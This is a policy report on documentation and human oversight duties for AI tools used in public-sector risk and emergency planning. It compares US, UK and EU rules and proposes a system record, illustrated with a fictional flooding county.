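# Model documentation and human oversight for AI in public-sector risk and emergency planning

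## How AI is used in risk and emergency planning

Risk and emergency planning is how public bodies, such as government departments, agencies and councils, prepare for disasters. They assess which hazards could strike an area, how likely each one is and what harm it would do. They also decide where to spend money on reducing that harm, and write down who will do what when a disaster happens. Artificial intelligence (AI), a loose term for computer systems that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, is now used in much of this work. Some tools estimate how deep a flood will be, others help decide which neighbourhood needs protection first, and chatbots draft parts of the plans. Planners do not always know that they are using AI. In *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026), a podcast from the US research organisation RAND, the researcher Glen Woodbury noted that common forecasting,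 mapping and translation tools already contain AI.

### The planning cycle

Planners work in a cycle of identifying hazards, assessing the risk from each, writing plans, exercising those plans and revising them. The second step produces a risk assessment, which is an estimate of how likely a hazard is and what harm it would do, along with how certain that estimate is.

Much of the United Kingdom's risk planning starts at the national level. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes a classified National Security Risk Assessment and its public version, the National Risk Register. Each risk has a lead department, which estimates its likelihood and impact over the next two to five years, and panels of technical and scientific experts review the estimates. Departments plan for each risk's "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst form it could plausibly take.

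Local bodies then do the same work for their own area. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives the fullest duties to "Category 1 responders", including the emergency services, councils and health bodies. The UK government's *Consultation Information* states that they must assess the risk of emergencies, use that assessment in their planning and put emergency plans in place. They coordinate through partnerships called Local Resilience Forums. In Wales, for example, the devolved government and the four Welsh forums adapt the national assessment to Welsh conditions. In November 2026, LocalGov's *Emergency planning* (2026), a news page for councils, reported that a House of Lords inquiry had found that central government was holding back local authorities' preparations.

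Exercise PEGASUS, the biggest pandemic exercise in UK history, brought together government departments, devolved governments and local forums over three core days. Its first findings fed into a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. The UK government's *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance* covers how organisations should draw lessons from exercises and real incidents.

The United States relies more on financial incentives. Local governments need an approved hazard mitigation plan, a plan for reducing long-term risk, to qualify for federal grant programmes that allocated over $3 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in its *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project*. FEMA's *Local Mitigation Planning Handbook* (2025) guides local planners through each task. As an example of the planning cycle, the board of Marion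 County, Florida, approved an updated plan in May 2021, FEMA approved it that July, and it ran until May 2026. The arrangement may change. The FEMA Review Council's recommendations include replacing the main mitigation grant and having states and localities lead disaster response, according to *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026) from NSDA, a US association of special-purpose local districts.

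### Three kinds of tool

An AI system is the whole tool in use: the data, the instructions, the interface and, at its centre, a model that turns inputs into outputs. Planners encounter three kinds, which are easiest to tell apart by their inputs and outputs.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | Measurements such as rainfall, river levels, terrain and building records | An estimate of a hazard, of who and what lies in its path, or of the damage |
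| Composite index | Several indicators for each place, such as flood exposure, age, income and car ownership | One score per place, and a ranking |
| Generative AI | Documents and written instructions | Text: search answers, summaries, draft chapters, exercise scenarios |

Predictive models have the strongest record. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that European science academies wrote for the European Commission, found that AI does best on hazards that recur often in similar conditions, such as floods, wildfires and droughts. A flood model that works in one river basin may still fail in another where the hydrology, sensors or historical records differ. Climate change also makes prediction harder, because models trained on past rainfall have to estimate future rainfall that follows a different pattern. Some models report high confidence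 just when they are wrong. SAPEA does cite progress on forecasting rare tropical cyclones, so weak performance on unusual events is not inevitable. It suggests combining AI with conventional physical models, which tend to make different errors.

Composite indices often contain no AI. An analyst can pick the indicators, set the weights and add up the scores in a spreadsheet. This report covers them because they influence the same funding decisions and are harder to check than a flood map. A flood map can be checked against the watermarks a flood leaves, but SAPEA points out that vulnerability and resilience have no such objective ground truth. The review describes a comparison in Burkina Faso between INFORM, an index whose structure comes from theory, and an index that used a statistical technique to find patterns in the data. Both used the same datasets, yet many of the communes (local districts)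 that ranked most vulnerable on one index ranked least vulnerable on the other. This doesn't show that either ranking is wrong, but a ministry that saw only one would not have known that the choice of method was determining where aid went. An index therefore needs the same testing and documentation as a model. So do tools that count people instead of ranking places, such as the UK's Risk Vulnerability Tool, which estimates how many people certain national risks would affect disproportionately. The Cabinet Office had an expert group review the tool and tried it out in the latest pandemic exercise.

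Generative AI is the newest type of AI in this field. In a 2024 FEMA pilot, communities in two of the agency's regions tried using language models, which produce text, to help write mitigation plans. The tools drew on public FEMA documents and existing plans, and people checked the output. FEMA concluded that improving users' understanding of AI and hearing from communities was "an important first step" before adding the technology to any existing process, as quoted by the news site FedScoop.

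### One county's flood plan

Ashby County is a fictional US county of 60,000 people on a river that floods. Its plan has a mitigation part, which sets out what to build, and an emergency part, which covers warnings, evacuation routes and shelters. The plan expires in eighteen months, so the county's planner starts on the update.

The planner uses generative AI first, asking an AI assistant to search forty years of storm reports, old plans and board minutes and list every flood they mention. The assistant lists eleven but misses a twelfth, in 1987, because the only surviving record of it is in a paper file that nobody scanned.

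The next step is the risk assessment, which uses a predictive model. The model uses rainfall, river and terrain data to estimate the water depth at every building in a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. (The chance of at least one such flood over 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.) A second model combines those depths with building records to estimate that the flood would reach 400 homes and cause $18 million of damage, an average of $45,000 a home.

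A county can afford one pumping station and uses a composite index to choose the site. Each district gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for flood exposure and one for social vulnerability. Riverside scores 0.9 for exposure and 0.4 for vulnerability, and Millfield scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, Riverside leads by 0.65 to 0.60. If the analyst instead gives exposure 40% of the weight and vulnerability 60%, Millfield leads by 0.62 to 0.60 and gets the pumping station, even though no measurement has changed.

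The assistant then drafts the chapters, the planner edits them, and the county board adopts the plan and sends it for approval. For the exercise, the assistant writes a scenario based on the model's flood map, and the staff discover that the route to the main shelter crosses a bridge that would be under water. But an exercise built on the county's own flood map cannot reveal errors in the map, because the players respond to the depths they are given. To find those errors, someone has to bring in evidence from outside the model, such as the 1987 file.

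The last step is revision, in which the assistant summarises the notes from the exercise and proposes changes. Practitioners are interested in this use but wary of it. The Australian article *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for enhanced lessons management* draws on a synthesis of 20 years of research to argue that AI could help agencies turn lessons into practice, which they have long struggled to do. CREST's *JESIP Research Symposium 2026* (2026) describes a January 2026 meeting of 70 British practitioners, researchers and officials, where a speaker from the UK Resilience Academy critically examined the same idea.

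### What emergency managers want from AI

*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of demand for AI in this field. It reports the results of workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute in the US, held between December 2025 and March 2026 with 49 participants from 37 government, nonprofit, intergovernmental and academic organisations.

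Officials from 14 jurisdictions considered public information and warning their most critical function, followed by planning and then operational coordination. They most often named situational awareness (knowing what is happening during an event) and planning as the functions that took the most time and resources. Small jurisdictions lacked the time to write the plans they needed. One city had more than 100 plans to keep track of, and one participant complained of leafing through a 120-page plan during an incident.

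The later workshops produced 40 possible uses for AI. Participants valued uses for situational awareness most. Planning uses came second, chosen about half as often, and included drafting and updating plans, storing them in searchable form, and spotting the conditions that should trigger an action in a plan. One official, the only emergency manager in his jurisdiction, already has language models do research overnight for the plans he writes during the day. Only two small jurisdictions and several experts expressed interest in using AI to choose mitigation projects.

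These people were a small group that Aspen Digital consulted, not a survey sample. With 14 jurisdictions, one answer moves a percentage by about seven points. The questions were also weighted towards response, because Aspen Digital had already limited the project to response and early recovery and asked which functions matter most in a disaster's early phases. The rankings are therefore weak evidence that planners care less about long-term risk. RAND found far fewer AI products for preparedness than for response, which suggests that suppliers also focus on response.

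The worries are probably more robust, because they recur elsewhere. Participants doubted that current models are accurate enough or protect privacy well enough, and they feared a loss of oversight and human judgment. Some managers expected less experienced staff to miss errors in a language model's output and base recommendations on them. Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), the companion report from the project's funder, adds overreliance. The UK Resilience Academy's *Resilience in the Age of AI* lists dependence on systems and reduced human oversight among the new risks.

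### Why planning errors are hard to see

When an AI system helps to refuse someone a benefit, the harm comes quickly and falls on an identifiable person, who can ask for reasons and appeal. Harm from planning errors is usually slower and harder to trace. Suppose Ashby's model underestimates the flood level in Millfield by half a metre. The pumping station goes to Riverside, and nobody in Millfield is told about the error. It does no harm until the river rises, perhaps nine years and one plan update later, when several hundred households are affected at once. By then, it is hard to separate the model's error from the effects of the index weights, a budget vote, a paragraph the assistant drafted and a culvert that nobody cleared.

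Planners can correct such errors only slowly from experience, because a county may wait decades for a flood that tests its map. A weather forecaster, by contrast, learns the next day whether a forecast was right. Even after a flood, the result is ambiguous, because a flood with a 1% chance of occurring each year can happen in the first year.

Planning errors predate AI. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that the UK's worst-case pandemic scenario before Covid-19 assumed influenza, and planners have since widened it to cover all five routes of transmission. In October 2026 LocalGov reported the Covid Inquiry's finding that poor planning in local government had contributed to the pandemic's devastating impact on adult social care. AI can spread errors more widely, since one supplier's flood model may put the same error into dozens of county plans. Planning can also overlap with decisions about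 individuals. For example, a register of residents who need help to evacuate is a planning document, but a mistake in it can harm one identifiable person.

Complaints from people harmed by a planning error will rarely reveal it in time, so public bodies need other ways to find such errors. The first is to keep records. A system record is an up-to-date file on a tool's purpose, owner, data, tests, limits and versions. An output record covers one result and lists its sources, model version, instructions, edits and reviewer. In Ashby, these records would show which flood map the board's vote was based on. The second is human oversight, which means supervision by people who can understand an output, question it, and reject it or stop the system. Oversight must counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. One jurisdiction in the Aspen Digital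 workshops has an experienced planner check a language model's assessment of plans against set criteria.

Data boundaries are rules, backed by technical controls, on what data may enter, stay in or leave an AI system. Ashby's evacuation register lists residents' medical needs, and a planner in a hurry could paste it into a personal chatbot account. The last control is a correction procedure, which covers the steps from a reported error to a repaired result. If a retired engineer uses the 1987 file to show that the Millfield depths are too low, the county has to fix the map and do the harder work of finding the damage estimate, district ranking, shelter list and grant application that relied on it.

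## Which uses trigger documentation and oversight duties

Keeping records and checking outputs takes staff time, so governments require the full set of duties for only some uses of AI. A US federal agency must ask how much a decision depends on the AI's output. A UK department asks whether a tool influences decisions that affect the public, and a public body in the European Union (EU) checks a fixed list of uses. Most planning tools inform a person who then decides, so they are often borderline under these tests, and many fall outside them.

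### The US test: a "principal basis" for a decision

The US rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to all executive departments and agencies in April 2025. It covers AI that federal agencies use, or that others use on their behalf, but does not bind states or counties.

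The heaviest duties apply to high-impact AI, which is AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. For planners, the relevant effects are those on human health and safety, on critical infrastructure or public safety, and on access to critical government resources. Before using such a system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment that sets out the system's purpose, expected benefits, possible harms and safeguards. An accountable official, the named person who answers for the system's use, must sign to accept the risk. If the agency cannot meet the minimum practices, it must stop using the AI.

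The memorandum does not define "principal basis". The phrase is "a principal basis", so an output can presumably qualify even when officials also relied on something else. But Vought accepts in a footnote that AI can be part of a sensitive decision process without being high-impact, if the decision does not rest mainly on its output. The agency decides how to treat cases between those points.

An agency can find a use high-impact whether or not a person supervises the decision, so having an official approve every output does not by itself exempt the use. The finding depends on how far the official relies on the output. An official who approves a model's recommendation without any other evidence has made that recommendation the basis of the decision.

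Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact in fifteen categories of use. These include the "safety-critical functions" of critical infrastructure and emergency services, and the design, construction or testing of public infrastructure that would endanger people if it failed. The second category could include a model that sets the height of a levee. The presumption applies only to AI that already serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action, and an agency can rebut it. To do so, an official explains in writing to the Chief AI Officer, a senior post that every agency must fill, why the use does not meet the definition of high-impact, and the agency publishes a summary with its reasons.

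Even a high-impact use can avoid some of the duties:

- **Pilots.** A trial is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable, and let people opt out where possible. The memorandum sets no maximum size or length. The opt-out also means little in planning, since a household cannot withdraw from a flood map.
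- **Waivers.** The Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary.

The memorandum excludes AI that forms part of a national security system, and its definition of AI leaves out software that follows only rules written by people. Most agencies must list their other AI uses in a public inventory at least once a year, whether or not those uses are high-impact. The inventory entry may be the only public record of an advisory planning tool.

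### The UK test: influence on decisions that affect the public

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) calls for a public record of a tool rather than a full programme of testing and oversight, and its scope is correspondingly wider. It covers any tool that has a "significant influence" on decisions that affect the public, even indirectly, or that members of the public use themselves. To judge a tool's effect on the public, officials consider whether it could materially affect individuals, organisations or groups, have a legal or economic impact on them, affect their rights, or change who receives a programme.

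"Significant influence" is an easier threshold to meet than "principal basis". A flood score that counts for a third of a funding decision could well be a significant influence, but a US agency might argue that it was not a principal basis. The UK standard also uses the deliberately broad term "algorithmic tools", which includes statistical models, and under the guidance a tool's use matters more than its complexity. For example, software that turns handwriting into text is probably out of scope when it digitises an archive, but may be in scope when it reads application forms, because misreading some people's handwriting could affect their chances. Similarly, a department that scanned old storm reports for storage would probably need no record, but it might need one if the scans supplied the flood history behind a funding decision.

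Ministers announced in February 2024 that the standard would become mandatory for central government departments and that they intended to extend it to the wider public sector. The guidance only encourages councils to complete records, although they and other local responders write most local emergency plans. The guidance calls for a record when a body pilots or deploys a tool, whereas the US memorandum makes an exception for pilots.

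### The EU test: a closed list

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Apart from AI in regulated products such as medical devices, these are systems for the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the list as exhaustive, so even a serious use is not high-risk under the annex unless an entry covers it. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the consolidated text of the Act (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) defines as the use that the provider (the developer or supplier) specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Two entries cover uses close to emergency planning.

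The first entry covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list flood defences. The European Commission also reads the entry narrowly, requiring that the AI directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and that a member state has formally identified the operator as critical. Systems that predict sewage overflows affecting drinking water qualify, as do those that link live water levels to lock management for road traffic, but tools that only inform or optimise do not. A study of which electricity substations would flood in a severe storm would therefore probably fall outside the entry, even if it determined where the operator built flood walls.

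In July 2026 the EU changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The Commission wrote its draft before this change, so the final version may interpret the entry differently.

The second entry, point 5(d), covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches first responders, sets priorities for dispatching them, or triages emergency patients. Forecasting tools fall under it only if their specific purpose is to decide when or where to send responders. The Commission excludes simulators for training responders and a system that identifies flood-prone regions and suggests mitigation strategies. It includes a wildfire system that clearly recommends where to allocate staff, even though people still make the decision.

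### The exception for preparatory tasks

Some systems that fall under an entry in Annex III are not classed as high-risk. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts, among other things, AI that performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching documents, provided the output has very little effect on that assessment. According to the Commission, general background information can meet this condition, but a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case cannot.

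In one of the Commission's examples, a system interprets weather-risk data before a probable flood or wildfire to help commanders decide where to place crews and flood barriers. The Commission treats this as setting dispatch priorities, which falls under point 5(d), but exempts the system as preparatory because analysts and the commander will evaluate and confirm the priorities.

This seems inconsistent with the treatment of the wildfire system, where staff also make the final decision. Under the Commission's own rule, a supplier cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement, although such involvement can help show that a task is preparatory. The two examples seem to differ mainly in that the wildfire system gives a clear recommendation. If so, adding a ranked list of places to send crews could make a risk map high-risk.

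The exception never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about an individual. A system that used medical records to predict which residents rescuers should reach first would therefore stay high-risk. Suppliers also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into modules, because the Commission assesses modules together when their joint output materially influences an individual decision. Suppliers decide for themselves whether the exception applies, but the law firm Cooley (2026) notes that they must still register an exempted system in an EU database.

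The guidelines are not law, but Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software vendor, expects regulators to start from the Commission's interpretation and advises anyone who departs from it to document their reasons. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### When the EU duties start

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the list of uses in Annex III.

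A system already in service before December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. The 2030 date appears in the paragraph on systems already in use, so a city that buys a new dispatch system in 2028 should not rely on it, although Cooley presents it as the deadline for public authorities' systems in general.

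Some duties already apply outside the high-risk category. Public bodies that use any AI system must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although they don't have to guarantee a particular level. Since 2 August 2026, newly launched chatbots have also had to be identified as AI, including any that answer residents' questions about flooding.

### One flood model, three uses

None of these rules binds Ashby County, because it is a US county. But suppose that a US federal agency, a UK central department and an EU city each had a copy of the county's machine-learning flood model and used it in three ways. In the first, the model's map is background in a risk assessment, alongside surveys and historical flood records. In the second, the body uses the model's predicted depths to rank neighbourhoods and pays for a pumping station in the one that ranks highest. In the third, the model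 runs on live rainfall data during a storm and sends crews to evacuate a district once the predicted depth there passes one metre.

| Use | US memorandum M-25-21 | UK transparency standard | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background map | Not high-impact, but listed in the inventory | Probably out of scope | Not high-risk |
| Ranking for spending | High-impact if the ranking is a principal basis for the decision | In scope | Not high-risk |
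| Evacuation trigger | Presumed high-impact | In scope | High-risk |

**Background map.** No decision rests mainly on the map, and it closely resembles the Commission's example of a system that identifies flood-prone regions. In the UK, the duties could change if the department put the map online and let residents look up their own address, because the tool would then interact directly with the public. Even with the same software, the duties could also change if an emergency manager copied the map's depths into the plan as evacuation thresholds, because the map would no longer be background. Vought treats a significant change of purpose as a modification of the system, so a US agency would need to classify it again.

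**Ranking for spending.** A US agency that automatically funds the top-ranked district is using the ranking as a principal basis for a safety decision. If it also weighed engineers' surveys, cost estimates and a public hearing, it could argue that the ranking was only one input. Ashby's pumping station went to Riverside under equal weights but to Millfield under a 40/60 split, so the choice of weights decided the outcome. Yet a spreadsheet that adds up scores using an analyst's weights follows only human-defined rules, so it is not AI under the US definition. The flood model that supplies the exposure scores may therefore need an impact assessment while the weights do not. The EU definition probably excludes the spreadsheet too, because it covers only systems that infer how to generate their outputs. The UK standard is the most likely of the three to cover the whole calculation.

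No entry in Annex III of the EU AI Act covers spending on flood defences. The entry on public assistance concerns whether an individual qualifies for essential benefits or services, so it does not cover decisions about whole neighbourhoods. A tool that decided which households received emergency housing support might be high-risk under that entry.

**Evacuation trigger.** All three tests apply. Sending crews to evacuate people is a safety-critical function of an emergency service, and having a duty officer confirm each instruction would not remove the US presumption. The Commission suggests that first-response services may include organisations that carry out evacuations, so point 5(d) also applies. But the EU result depends on what the supplier designs the system to do. If it only reported the predicted depth and left the commander to decide, it might qualify as preparatory or fall outside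 the entry. A system that sent warnings to residents' phones without dispatching anyone would also not clearly fit point 5(d).

The spending decision therefore has the patchiest coverage, although it may determine which households are protected for decades.

### How one department applied the US test

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) classifies its own AI tools. In January 2026 it listed 205 active uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). It classified 51 as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46, more than a fifth of the total, as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. For most of the 46, DHS argued that the AI only supported a decision and was not its principal basis. One of the 46 was a tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records. DHS considered it exempt because its outputs were limited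 to standardised address data.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact uses or stop using them. DHS did not post an updated inventory until July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). By then, DHS had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages of deployment and had generally filled in their risk management sections. Between April and July, the public had no way to check whether the safeguards were in place.

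Some of the changes removed information. Customs and Border Protection, part of DHS, downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and deleted the risk management details it had entered. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status, although DHS said the tool had been operational since September 2025. It also erased every safeguard field for the tool. Those fields had all read "in-progress", so little information was lost, but the entry no longer showed that the work was unfinished. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the documentation for a system shrinks when DHS decides the system is lower risk.

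Other entries show that the process can work. DHS said it downgraded a visa database because the database was an advanced search function whose outputs were not a principal basis for any decision. It also reclassified a tool used in airport screening as high-impact and added information on the tool's safeguards.

The controversial entries mostly concern immigration and travel. FedScoop doesn't give a classification for any tool used by FEMA, which is also part of DHS. The closest case to emergency work is a Coast Guard system for detecting people in distress in the water. DHS listed it as high-impact and has since retired it. The earlier inventory had called the system a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. The DHS inventory is therefore good evidence of how an agency can use the "principal basis" test and the pilot exemption, but weak evidence of how federal emergency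 planners classify flood models.

### How wide the duties should be

The main argument for a narrow scope is that compliance is costly and slow. The European Commission defends its short list as a way to spare most AI systems unnecessary burdens, and the EU delayed the duties partly because compliance was more burdensome than expected. In planning, delay can also be dangerous. If a better flood model has to wait a year for an independent review, the county keeps using the old map for that year. The US waiver rule addresses this problem by allowing an exception where compliance would increase the overall risk. The burden would be heaviest for small jurisdictions, which told Aspen Digital that they already lacked time to write their plans.

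The amount of work depends on the duty. The UK government found that most teams need about three to five hours to write a transparency record once they have the information. For a department with 40 tools in scope, that is up to about 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time, plus time to collect the facts and get the text cleared. Impact assessments, independent reviews and appeals take much more work. That could be a reason not to require them for every map, but it is not a good reason to skip a short record of each one.

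Critics of narrow scope also doubt that "advisory" is a safe category. Vought himself lists risks that arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision, although the minimum practices apply only where the output is a principal basis for the decision. Calling a model's answer advice makes little difference if staff rarely depart from it. An agency that classifies its own tools also has an incentive to call them supportive, since that means less work.

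Public bodies would do better to reserve the more demanding duties for high-impact uses and keep a short system record for any tool that influences a plan or a budget. When a public body decides that a tool falls outside the rules, it should record the reason and keep the safeguard information it already has, so that others can check the decision later. It can also test whether an output is only background by asking if the plan or budget would change without it. In Ashby, a small shift in the weights moves the pumping station from one district to another, so the board could hardly describe the index as background.

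## What the record of an AI system should contain

A system record lets people who did not choose or build a tool judge how far to rely on it. In planning, those people often arrive years later. Ashby County's flood map could stay in its plan for five years, and in that time the planner who ordered it could leave and the supplier could replace the model. Nobody may then know which version produced the map, where that version had been tested or who agreed to rely on it, unless someone wrote these things down at the time.

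### Nine fields and who needs them

The record should open with the tool's purpose and the uses that the public body has ruled out. Planners in other departments need this information because they see the finished map without the reasons for making it. If nobody writes down that Ashby's map is unsuitable for setting evacuation thresholds, an emergency manager may use its depths to set them. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the UK guide to checking government analysis, warns that the risk of misuse is greater when several groups share a model.

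The record should name the accountable official so that anyone who finds an error knows whom to contact. Without a name, a complaint can be passed between the planner, the IT department and the supplier, none of whom has the authority to withdraw the map. People change jobs, so the record should also give the official's post and a team email address.

The model field needs the exact version number and settings. Without them, an analyst who reruns the model and gets different flood depths cannot tell whether the river or the software has changed.

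Data origin covers both the data the supplier used to build the model and the data the public body feeds into it, which are easy to confuse. The Government Digital Service (2025), in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory across Government*, announced a new version of the UK template that separates them. A flood model built on excellent data from other rivers will still give wrong depths in Ashby if the county's terrain survey predates a new road embankment. For both kinds of data, a reviewer needs the source, the area covered, and the first and last dates.

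Test results are the part of the record where planning differs most from other uses of AI. A county needs results for each hazard, size of event and place, so one overall accuracy figure is of little use to it. Planners describe a flood's size by its return period, the average time between floods at least that large. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a return period of 100 years. If Ashby's river gauge has run for 33 years, the chance that those years include even one such flood is only about 28%. Any local test has therefore probably used smaller floods, and the depths on the 100-year map are an extrapolation, which an engineer would want to know when deciding how high to build a wall.

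The record should describe the system's known limits as conditions a planner could recognise on the ground, such as "does not represent blocked culverts". If it leaves these limits out, readers may assume that unshaded areas on a flood map will stay dry.

The board needs to see how the tool's output is used in the decision and how much weight it carries. Ashby's flood model supplies the exposure scores, which make up half of the index. Riverside leads Millfield only while exposure has more than about 43% of the weight. Even at equal weights, Millfield would move ahead if its exposure score were above 0.6 instead of 0.5. A fairly small error in one score could therefore have sent the pumping station to the wrong district.

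The record of an approval should state who checked the tool, what they objected to and who accepted the risk, because an auditor cannot tell from a signature alone whether anyone checked the work. The Government Analysis Function names four roles: a commissioner who requests the analysis, an analyst, an assurer who checks the work and an approver. One person may hold several of these roles on a simple job, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people.

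The last field is a review date. The Government Analysis Function also suggests a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis or model. Without either date, a map stays in use because nobody has a reason to review it.

### Model cards and datasheets

Many of these fields come from two proposals. Timnit Gebru and colleagues began circulating *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet describing how each component performs. A datasheet for a dataset explains why someone created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, which uses suit it and who maintains it. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card gives the model's intended uses, training and test data, performance and limitations.

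Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report performance separately for different groups of people and conditions, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. For the same reason, a flood model's record should report performance separately for different river basins, types of terrain and sizes of flood.

Many developers adopted model cards but filled them in unevenly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but the cards often mentioned limitations and rarely described them in detail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reviews earlier research with similar findings, including a gap between the performance that providers claimed and what users got. A county can therefore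 copy the technical description from its supplier's card but is unlikely to find the local test results there.

Newer formats still leave gaps. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that these lists almost always included the fields identifying the model but often lacked those on datasets, limitations and safety. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting test results, but only for language models, so it could help with Ashby's drafting assistant but not its flood model.

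Public registers of AI tools often have no place for model cards or datasheets. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) found no field for attaching them in the Dutch standard, the standard shared by a network of European cities, or a proposal for a German register. The UK template does let a team attach a card for each dataset.

### What the official forms cover

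The US impact assessment is mainly a case for using the system. Vought's memorandum on high-impact AI requires the agency to compare the expected benefits with its existing process, summarise the data and explain why they suit the purpose, describe the possible harms of using or not using the AI, and set out costs and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who had no part in development then reviews the document, but the memorandum doesn't require the reviewer to have expertise in the relevant hazard, such as flooding. The reviewer's comments stay in the file and go to the official who signs to accept the risk, so that official cannot later claim not to have seen the objections.

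The UK government's *Algorithmic transparency template* (2021) divides the transparency record into two tiers. Tier 1 is a single sheet in plain language for the public, and Tier 2 is eight more sheets for specialists such as journalists and researchers. Tier 2 is strong on how a tool fits into a decision. In the worked example, a fictional council uses an algorithm to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. The record covers the spreadsheets the algorithm replaced, the alternatives the council considered, the point at which staff review the results, and how parents appeal.

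Many planning models will never have such a record. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets a narrower scope than the standard's wording suggests, and gives flood-risk prediction as an example of a use that probably falls outside the mandatory requirement. A ranking used to decide which neighbourhood gets a pumping station is closer to a specific decision about a group, so it could still need a record.

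*The AQuA Book* fits planning models better. It recommends a log of every assumption, with its effect, its reliability, and who made it and signed it off. There are similar logs for data and decisions. A short assurance statement should describe the checks, the known limitations, and anything analysts ran out of time to check. Departments should also publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year.

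Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that suppliers of high-risk systems must write for regulators. It covers the system's purpose, version, design, training data, tests, risks and monitoring plan. Customers receive instructions for use instead. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and suppliers and users must generally keep those logs for at least six months. That may be long enough to investigate a dispatch error, but a flood wall planned with an AI system can remain in use for decades after the logs are deleted.

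The table compares the forms with what a planner needs. "Partly" means that a careful author could include the information under a broader heading.

| What planning needs | Model card and datasheet | US impact assessment | UK transparency record | EU technical documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded uses | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Accountable official in the public body | No | Yes | Yes | No |
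| Model version | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data cut-off date | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Places where the model is valid | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Test results by return period | No | No | No | No |
| Place in the decision | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Independent reviewer's comments | No | Yes | No | No |
| Review date | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |

None of the forms has a field for return period, and data dates and geographic validity appear only if the author thinks to include them. These gaps are understandable because governments designed most of these forms for decisions about people. A planning body can add the missing fields to whichever form it already has to complete.

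### A specimen record

Ashby's record for its flood model could fit on a page. All the details are fictional.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimates river flood depth at each building for the risk assessment and mitigation plan |
| Excluded uses | Evacuation triggers; design height of flood walls |
| Accountable official | Director of emergency management (name and team email) |
| Model and version | Supplier's model, version 3.2, default settings; produced the county map in March 2026 |
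| Data origin | Supplier: 140 river basins, to December 2021. County: river gauge 1993–2025, terrain survey 2019, building records January 2026 |
| Tests | Riverside, 25-year flood of 2011: average error 0.2 m and largest 0.5 m at 18 watermarks. Millfield: not tested. 100-year flood: not tested anywhere in the county |
| Known limits | Leaves out blocked culverts and the road embankment built in 2022 |
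| Place in the decision | Supplies exposure scores, half the weight in the district ranking. Millfield overtakes Riverside if its exposure score exceeds 0.6 |
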